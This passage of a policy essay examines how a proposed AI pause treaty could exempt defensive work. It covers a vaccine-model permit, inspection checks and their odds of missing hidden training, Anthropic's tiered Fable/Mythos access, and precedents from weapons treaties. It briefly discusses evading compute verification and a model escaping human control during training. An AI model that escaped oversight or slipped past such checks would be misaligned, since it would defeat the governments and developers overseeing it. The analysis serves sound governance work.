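However, permission to do research does not include permission to train. A team could lawfully invent a better way to train protein models but could not use it in a mid-sized run until the technical body added it to the list. If the method also turned out to improve language models, the team would have accidentally made a restricted discovery. The draft provides a secure channel for reporting and containing such discoveries.

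Enforcement relies on whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and, at some organisations, resident auditors from the United States and China. One reason to place auditors at an organisation is that its projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research, as those of a company developing narrow AI could easily be. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier draft, Scher (2025) called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

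### A vaccine model applies

Suppose an American public health laboratory wants to train a model that designs vaccines against new viruses. The model has 50 billion weights and is trained on ten trillion tokens of DNA and protein data. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the ban threshold. It would take about five weeks on two thousand H100 chips at half speed.

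| Step | What has to happen | How it could stall | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carveout | The director judges the project safe and neither government vetoes it | The director fears that the model could help someone strengthen a virus | A company presents a general model as medical |
| Report | Staff examine the code and data | Privacy law prevents the laboratory from showing patient records | A rival learns which diseases the country is preparing for |
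| Technique check | Inspectors find every method on the list | The model uses a new design for long DNA sequences | A government delays listing a method while its own laboratories copy it |
| Site approval | Both inspectors sign | One inspector waits for instructions from home | A government trades its signature for a concession on something else |
| Training | The technical body tests checkpoints | A checkpoint predicts which mutations evade immunity, so the technical body stops the run | Somebody copies a checkpoint |

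A vaccine designer needs a model that can predict immune evasion, so stopping the training run because the model has that ability would be awkward. The technical body would have to decide beforehand that the ability is acceptable for this laboratory to have. But Article IV covers training and sets no conditions on who may use the finished model, so the permit would have to add them.

The laboratory could also wait a long time, because Article IV sets no deadline for a decision. Elsewhere the draft does set short deadlines, giving a country accused of breaking the treaty 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to respond. Article IV also does not require an inspector to give reasons for refusing. If the laboratory's government disputed a refusal, the case would go to the Executive Council, where the United States and China would again have to agree.

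A sensible laboratory would probably apply to train a smaller model first. Training a model with ten billion weights on the same data would take 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below the ban threshold. A medical carveout could then give the model a presumption of approval, although both inspectors would still have to sign.

In a serious outbreak, the director could use the thirty-day emergency power to raise the compute limits. Scher and colleagues seem to have intended the power for lowering limits, but the wording would also allow raising them. The laboratory needs slightly more than thirty days, but it could finish in time with twice as many chips. The higher limit would apply to everyone else too.

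Under the draft's definitions, countries must assume that any unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence, even if the model covers only viruses. Other countries could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. This rule prevents a government from passing off a forbidden project as medical research, but it gives little leeway to an honest laboratory that needs to start quickly.

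### Secret work and rival vetoes

Defence work is harder to fit into this procedure than public health. The draft allows lighter inspection at sensitive sites, with more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. That may be enough for a defence ministry that only runs existing models. To train a larger model, the ministry would still have to follow Article IV, which requires an inspector from each country at the site.

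The rules on sharing information also conflict. The technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. Another article prevents countries from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees. It is unclear which rule would apply to a checkpoint the technical body has already received.

For a flaw-finder, the training data may be as sensitive as the model. If an American agency trained it on unrepaired flaws in the agency's own systems, the Chinese inspector would learn where those systems could be attacked. The agency could avoid this by repairing the flaws first and submitting only old ones. It would lose some of the most recent examples, but probably not many.

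The veto is also more of a problem for computer security than for vaccines. Blocking a vaccine model during an outbreak puts a government's own people at risk, but blocking a rival's model for finding software flaws may leave the rival's networks easier to break into. Governments would probably get around this by approving each other's projects, which would give both sides better defensive tools and the offensive abilities that come with them.

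Such trades would also widen the exemption. Scher and colleagues argue that their treaty can resist short-term pressure because loosening it requires both governments to agree. But the director can grant a carveout without amending the treaty, and it stands unless somebody objects. The two governments appoint the director for four years but can recall the director at any time, so they may remove one who refuses a project they both want. After one car company gets a carveout for a driving model with broad knowledge of the world, its competitors will ask for one too.

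### What an inspector could check

Scher describes several ways to tell whether chips are training a model or only running one. In a large training run, groups of chips constantly exchange updates to the weights, but groups running a finished model exchange very little. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups, which would make large-scale training very slow while leaving ordinary use mostly unaffected. Better methods for training over slow connections would make this limit less effective, which is one reason the treaty restricts research on them.

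The vaccine laboratory has permission to train, so it needs the fast connections. Inspectors could instead rerun parts of the work on other chips and compare the results. Suppose they divide the record of the run into 1,000 pieces and rerun 30 at random, which takes 3% of the original compute. They would have about a 4% chance of missing the violation if the laboratory used a tenth of the pieces for something else, and about a 74% chance if it used one in a hundred. Random checks are therefore likely to find a second large model hidden inside an approved run, but likely to miss a small one.

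Scher stresses that this research is at an early stage. Chips could in principle report what computations they run, but current chips are not secure enough to rely on if the state that owns them wants to cheat.

Even a perfect check would only show that the laboratory ran the declared code on the declared data. Inspectors would notice if a developer was really training a chatbot, because protein sequences are easy to tell from ordinary text. But if a vaccine designer and a tool for strengthening viruses have the same code and data, inspectors cannot tell them apart without knowing who will use the finished model.

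### One model for two groups of users

Anthropic already sorts users in this way. In November 2026 it released one underlying model under two names (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Mythos 5.2 has more permissive safeguards, and organisations doing useful work in security or biomedical research can apply to use it.

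Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the Fable version scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research and the Mythos version scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards. A gap this small suggests that the safeguards hinder most scientists only a little, but they are a bigger obstacle for people who work close to the dangerous subjects. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash against the first Fable model for rerouting questions about biology, chemistry and computer security to an older model.

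Mythos is useful enough in biology to make vetting its users worthwhile. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which participants had 16 hours to complete a task with the model. In a scenario involving viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without Mythos would take 15 working days. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often misjudged which technical details mattered.

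Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms for security work. It has three tiers, Defense, Red Team and Specialized, and individuals can apply only for Defense. Anthropic considers what an applicant does, whether it can confirm the applicant's identity, and whether somebody might divert the model or force the applicant to share access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. For the Specialized tier, it reviews every organisation together with the US government.

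Approved users still face restrictions. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval letter from September, limits the customer to the uses in its application. It also keeps the blocks on activities such as large-scale data theft and building systems that control hijacked computers. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

A hospital could use the programme on its own software if it passed the review and met the security requirements. The small company that makes the flaw-finder would have more trouble, because under the October 2026 terms Anthropic was not yet accepting applications to build the model into products for customers. Anthropic was accepting applications for managed services, which would let the small company's staff run the model on the hospital's software and deliver a report or repaired code without giving the hospital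 direct access to the model. This protects the model better than selling copies of a scanner, though the report would be valuable to a thief.

Reviewers will still make mistakes in both directions. Suppose 10,000 organisations apply and 1% of them are fronts for criminals. If reviewers catch 95% of the fronts and wrongly reject 5% of the honest applicants, five fronts get access and 495 defenders don't. But the fronts only get accounts, which Anthropic can close, and that is much less dangerous than getting the model's weights. Anthropic also keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default to look for misuse. Some customers with confidential work are exempt, which makes any misuse harder to investigate.

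The US government has also shown that it can cut off approved users. Export controls made Mythos 5, an earlier version, unavailable in mid-2026, and Anthropic restored it for a group of US organisations only after the government agreed. A hospital that relies on such a model needs another way to protect itself if the government withdraws permission.

OpenAI also has a separate security model, GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic lists it at 61% on a test of cyberattack scenarios and Mythos 5.2 at 76.3%, but the two models were tested on different tasks, so the scores do not show which is better.

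### What approved defenders have found

Project Glasswing, which first gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, had uncovered more than 129,000 verified vulnerabilities by October 2026, according to *Anthropic、Cyber Verification Programを拡張* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security news site. This is strong evidence that vetted access lets defenders find flaws on a scale that would be hard to match by hand.

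Finding flaws does not by itself show that systems are safer, because many of the flaws may still be unfixed. When Anthropic (2026) announced its Cyber Mission, a programme to help secure infrastructure and open-source software, it admitted that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. It now offers free scans to open-source projects and sends engineers to help protect infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. A pause on new models would not prevent any of this work.

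### Why a pause cannot simply copy this

Fable and Mythos show that a company can give the public and selected defenders different abilities without training two models. They differ in their safeguards and in who may use them, and these limits would not restrain someone who stole the weights.

Anthropic could offer this choice because it had already built the model, and a pause on frontier AI would forbid building such a model. Existing models pose less difficulty. Under the treaty by Scher and colleagues, Anthropic could keep offering Mythos 5.2 to approved defenders. The bill by Sanders and Casar is less clear because it bans possession of a "system" that displays a dangerous trait. Fable might be legal and Mythos illegal if "system" includes the safeguards, but both would probably be illegal if it means only the weights.

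For a new model, a government could combine the two kinds of permission by granting a permit to train it on condition that only approved defenders use it. This would suit the vaccine model, whose main danger is misuse. It would work much less well for a successor to Mythos, because a model could escape human control during training or testing, before any customer has applied to use it. The summer's break-ins happened while the developers themselves were testing their models.

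The United States and China would also have to agree on who counts as a defender. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel access, so a hospital in Shanghai would probably struggle to get approval. China would have little reason to sign a permit for a model that protects only American hospitals. The two governments might agree on a list of hospitals and water companies in both countries, but each would have to accept that its spies would find those networks harder to enter.

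## How earlier bans exempted protective work

Governments have previously tried to separate defence from attack in bans on germ weapons, nerve agents, risky virus experiments and nuclear explosions. They faced much the same problem as the inspector in the hospital case, because a laboratory needs anthrax to test a vaccine against it.

### Germs for protective purposes

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, exempts work by its purpose. Article I, as reproduced by NTI, a nonprofit focused on weapons of mass destruction, forbids countries to make or keep germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic work prevents disease, for example through vaccination. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the International Committee of the Red Cross, notes that the ban is therefore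 not absolute. The treaty gives no figures for permitted quantities and has no inspectors, so in practice each country decides for itself how much of a germ such as anthrax its vaccine research needs.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially worked on medicines, vaccines and pesticides. Some of that civilian work was real, and a tank that grows bacteria for a pesticide can also grow anthrax, so the weapons work was hard to detect. Tens of thousands of people worked in the Soviet germ weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Foreign experts argued over that explanation for more than a decade. Defectors eventually described the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in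 1992.

The programme was illegal even under this loose clause. But without numerical limits or inspectors, a weapons programme could pass for a lawful one, and genuine defenders had no good way to prove that their work was defensive.

American officials ran into the second problem in September 2001, when the New York Times revealed three secret biodefence projects. In one, the CIA built and tested a copy of a small Soviet germ bomb. In another, a Pentagon agency assembled a germ factory from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. Both projects used only harmless substitutes for dangerous germs. The third was a plan to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had modified, to find out whether the American vaccine still worked against it.

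The US government considered all of this lawful because the purpose was defensive. Critics had their strongest case against the CIA's copy of the Soviet bomb, because a second clause of Article I bans equipment designed to deliver germs for hostile purposes and does not repeat the protective exception. The copy's legality depends on whether "designed" refers to the intentions of the Soviet engineers or those of the CIA.

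Switzerland had expected trouble with this clause and reserved the right to decide for itself which equipment it covered. The United States objected, arguing, according to the ICRC, that the treaty bans only items whose design shows either that they could have no other use or that they were intended to be capable of the forbidden use. The ICRC notes that few items meet those criteria. By analogy, the first criterion would never ban a general AI model, because such a model always has another use.

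Countries spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk. If a Chinese inspector asked to see an American agency's cyber defence data, the agency would probably make the same argument.

### Nerve agents by weight

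The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also allows protective work, such as testing gas masks and antidotes against real nerve agents. It adds limits on quantities and a system of inspections. The strictest rules apply to chemicals on a list called Schedule 1, which the UK Government (2016) describes as having a history as weapons and little or no lawful use.

Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time and may acquire no more than one tonne in any year. The annex also limits where production may take place. By comparison, the United States declared nearly 28,000 tonnes of chemical weapons when it joined the treaty.

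| Site | Permitted purposes | Limit on production |
|---|---|---|
| One small-scale facility per country | Research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective | The national limit of one tonne |
| One further facility per country | Protective | 10 kg a year |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | 10 kg a year each |
| Ordinary laboratories | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Under 100 g a year each |

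At the small-scale facility, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. The combined capacity of all vessels larger than five litres may not exceed 500 litres, and production lines must not be set up to run continuously. Inspectors can therefore get useful evidence by measuring a vessel, without having to judge anyone's intentions. The operator must describe a new facility to the treaty's inspectorate, the OPCW, at least 180 days before it opens, then report each year's production and forecast the next year's. Inspectors visit the site and can monitor it with instruments.

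The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter with protective work than with medical research. An ordinary laboratory may make up to 100 grams a year of the most tightly controlled chemicals for medical research without declaring it, but may not make any for protective purposes. That seems sensible, since protective work is often military and gives people practice with the weapons. Proposals for AI, by contrast, tend to treat a defensive purpose as a reason for lighter rules.

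The small laboratories also leave a gap. Ten thousand of them making just under 100 grams each would together come close to the one-tonne limit, and none would have to report it. This would be a poor way to build an arsenal, but splitting a large training run into many small ones is much easier.

One rule wrongly blocked useful work until it was amended. Schedule 1 includes saxitoxin, a poison that accumulates in shellfish, and laboratories need tiny amounts of it for medical tests. Countries had to give 30 days' notice before sending any of it abroad. The amendment lets them give notice as late as the time of transfer for shipments of up to five milligrams for medical or diagnostic use.

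The quantity limits do little against small attacks. In 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury needed only a tiny fraction of a kilogram of a Novichok nerve agent. Using any poison as a weapon was already illegal, but Novichok agents were not on the list that triggers declarations and inspections. According to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022), the 2019 decision to add three families of chemicals and one single chemical to Schedule 1 was the first change to the lists since the treaty took effect, 22 years earlier. A list of dangerous AI abilities would be out of date long before 22 years had passed.

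Inspectors also mostly see what a country chooses to declare. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals after joining in 2013, yet its forces used sarin again in 2017. The treaty lets countries demand a "challenge inspection" of an undeclared site, and Scher and colleagues copy that mechanism in their AI treaty. They are encouraged that countries have declared 97 weapons factories and verifiably destroyed most of them.

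The UK Government explains that plants making many ordinary organic chemicals must also declare themselves and accept inspections, because their versatile equipment could be used to make poisons. These plants are probably the treaty's closest counterpart to general-purpose AI. The treaty allows them to operate under monitoring, as a reporting law would allow for large models but a pause would not.

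### Virus experiments and the urgent exception

The United States tried a permit instead of a quantity limit after two mishaps at government laboratories, one with anthrax and one with bird flu. In October 2014, the government paused new federal funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, in which scientists give a germ new or stronger abilities (U.S. Government, 2014). The pause covered work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or more contagious among them through the airways. It did not cover tests of natural viruses unless the tests were likely to strengthen them.

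The protective exemption was in a footnote, which allowed the head of a funding agency to let a project continue if it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". In November, the U.S. Government (2014) published answers to common questions, which added that this decision had to be in writing and that flu surveillance should generally continue.

Some surveillance had already stopped. KBIA (2014), a Missouri public radio station, reported that the flu researcher Stacey Schultz-Cherry had been ordered to stop projects that included tracking circulating flu viruses. MERS researchers also complained. They had no small laboratory animal for studying the disease, and adapting the virus to infect mice can make it more harmful to a mammal, which the pause forbade. Matthew Frieman, who studied MERS, said the pause had come at potentially the worst time, because a dozen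 more people had recently fallen ill.

The exemptions undid some of this damage. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reported that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that 10 of them later received money through case-by-case exemptions. Officials exempted almost half of the projects they had stopped, so either the ban was too broad or they gave exemptions too easily. The surveillance and MERS cases suggest that the ban was at least partly too broad. Some critics wanted a stricter ban. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thought experiments that make viruses more dangerous had done almost nothing to prepare the world for a pandemic, and he wanted the ban to cover privately funded research too.

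The pause's main gap was privately funded work. The government could easily enforce the pause on projects it was paying for, because it knew which ones they were, but it could only ask everyone else to stop voluntarily. An AI pause that worked the same way would barely affect the frontier laboratories, which pay for their own training runs.

The government had planned to finish its review within a year. It took more than three, and the pause ended in December 2017, according to *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research. *Research Reviews*, from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), records that the review group set up to replace the pause examined only four projects while its rules were in force, including two that the pause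 had already affected.

### The 2025 order without exceptions

A second American pause began in May 2025 with a White House executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which blamed the previous administration for weak oversight of dangerous gain-of-function research. The order covered work on any infectious agent or toxin, not just three viruses, if the work involved any of seven kinds of result, including resistance to useful drugs, and could have significant consequences for society. In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) said that NIH would suspend projects that met the definition and would not accept requests for exceptions.

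The suspensions hit tuberculosis research hard because scientists often study bacteria that resist a drug to learn how the drug works, and on a literal reading that can look like making a germ more dangerous. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among more than 40 suspended grants. A senior NIH official had flagged another 172 for possible suspension. The American Society for Microbiology replied that the suspensions were hampering the development of treatments and diagnostic tests, and that the research already went through strict safety reviews.

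The number of grants was high partly because NIH overruled its own specialists. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said that staff at its infectious disease institute had listed the projects that might qualify, then "inappropriately" removed those they judged safe. Matthew Memoli, NIH's second in command, ordered them to submit the full list. Stopping every doubtful case can be reasonable for a few weeks while somebody checks, but the flagged projects were still paused more than a year later. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said in July 2026 that they would stay paused until NIH had its own rules in place.

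Those rules were to come from the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the replacement policy that Hanke and colleagues were still awaiting. It permanently bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research but says it does not prohibit developing medical defences against biological weapons. Doubtful projects go to a single independent review body, which should normally answer within 90 days. In a declared emergency, or for work critical to national security, an agency can ask for an answer within 30 days.

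Even the fast review only decides whether a project falls outside the ban. A project inside the ban apparently cannot get a waiver, however urgent it is. But under a footnote to the definition, officials should weigh a project's value for medical defences against the possible harm to society, so the definition now in effect contains the protective exemption. Lipsitch, who had wanted tighter controls, said the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' digest *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

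The policy relies on scientists to declare in writing whether their work might be dangerous. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. At that rate, a laboratory that gives one false "no" has a 75% chance of avoiding an audit, and one that gives five has about a 24% chance that none of them is audited. An institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years for a violation, so even this chance of being audited may deter most universities.

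Research done purely on computers is exempt unless it involves a foreign country or organisation on a list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted that the policy mentions the risks of AI but does not ban using it in hazardous biological projects. The 2014 pause also left out computer modelling. A scientist may therefore ask an AI model to design a more contagious virus, and the funding rules apply once the scientist proposes to make it. That line is defensible in biology because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. Computer security has no separate production step, because an attack program can be used as soon as it is written.

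### Peaceful nuclear explosions

The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Scher and colleagues point out that it allowed underground explosions because they were hard to detect. The United States and the Soviet Union used these to test weapons, but also for engineering. The Soviet Union set off more than 120 "peaceful" explosions for purposes such as creating a reservoir and sealing burning gas wells. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised countries without nuclear weapons a share of the benefits of peaceful explosions.

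Peaceful nuclear explosions are difficult to exempt because a device for digging a reservoir is also a nuclear bomb. India, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded one underground in May 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

Two months after the Indian explosion, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty in 1976 applied the same cap to individual peaceful explosions, so neither side could gain by calling a large weapon test peaceful. Groups of explosions could exceed the cap in total, but only if the other side could measure each explosion, and that side had the right to send observers to the largest groups.

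Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton cap as a precedent for their compute limits, and argue that a numerical limit avoids disputes over what words mean. That is true, but it can cause disputes over measurement. In the 1980s, American officials accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the cap, although estimates of explosion size from earthquake sensors could be wrong by about a factor of two. The two treaties took effect only in 1990, after both sides agreed on better ways to measure. Outsiders' estimates of a company's training compute can be at least as uncertain as the estimates of Soviet tests were.

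The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 dropped the exemption for peaceful explosions. It bans weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion", because a country could learn something about weapons from any nuclear explosion. China had wanted to keep peaceful explosions as an option. As a compromise, a future conference can reconsider allowing them, but every country present would have to agree, and the explosions could bring no military benefit. The treaty is still not in force, though its network of sensors already operates. Because the ban is total, the sensors only need to detect that a nuclear explosion took place, and nobody has to determine its purpose.

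The ban on nuclear explosions wrongly blocks a few genuine engineering projects, but most governments did not mind much. The gas that American engineers released with nuclear explosions was radioactive, which made it hard to sell, and ordinary explosives could do many of the other jobs. Giving up AI that finds software flaws would be a much greater loss, as the results of Project Glasswing show. When a technology's useful and harmful uses cannot be separated, a total ban is therefore a good answer only if people can do without the useful ones.

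### Where the comparison with AI fails

Scher and colleagues use arms control precedents to defend their caps, declarations and inspections. The other parallels in the table are analogies and are weaker evidence.

| Earlier rule | Closest rule for AI | Who draws the comparison | What is different about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germs allowed for protective purposes | "AI for the protection of hospitals" | Analogy only | The same model can do thousands of unrelated jobs |
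| Declared chemical plants | Declared sites for clusters of more than sixteen H100 chips | Scher and colleagues | A copy can leave the site without anything going missing |
| Waivers for urgent virus research | Carveouts for medical technology | Analogy only | Developers do not depend on government grants |
| 150-kiloton cap | Cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on training | Scher and colleagues | Better algorithms get more ability from the same computation |

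Chemical inspections work by checking that quantities add up, a method that copying undermines for AI models. Suppose a facility declares that it made eight kilograms of a nerve agent, used five in tests and shipped one to an approved laboratory, which should leave two. If the inspector finds one and a half, someone has to explain the missing half kilogram. But a thief can copy an AI model without removing the original, and even the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-V3 fit on one large hard disk. A country could declare a single defensive model and show it to every inspector, yet still have given copies to its army and intelligence services.

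A fixed numerical limit is also less useful for AI. A compute limit has to keep falling because the same amount of compute produces more capable systems over time, whereas the chemical weapons treaty can keep its one-tonne limit because a kilogram of nerve agent will be no deadlier in 2031 than it is today.

Frontier models have so many uses that the purpose clause is harder to apply to them than it was to germs. An inspector who finds a stock of anthrax in a bread factory has reason to be suspicious, because making bread doesn't require anthrax. But a bank, a school and a weapons laboratory can all have a good reason to hold the same frontier model, so an inspector who finds it learns very little about what its owner is doing.

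AI is easier to police than germ weapons in one respect. A germ weapons laboratory can look like any other laboratory, but Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as about 10,000 H100 chips. Building a frontier model is more like testing a nuclear bomb, since few organisations can do it and it is hard to hide. Once the model exists, however, it is more like a germ, because anyone who gets a copy can make more.
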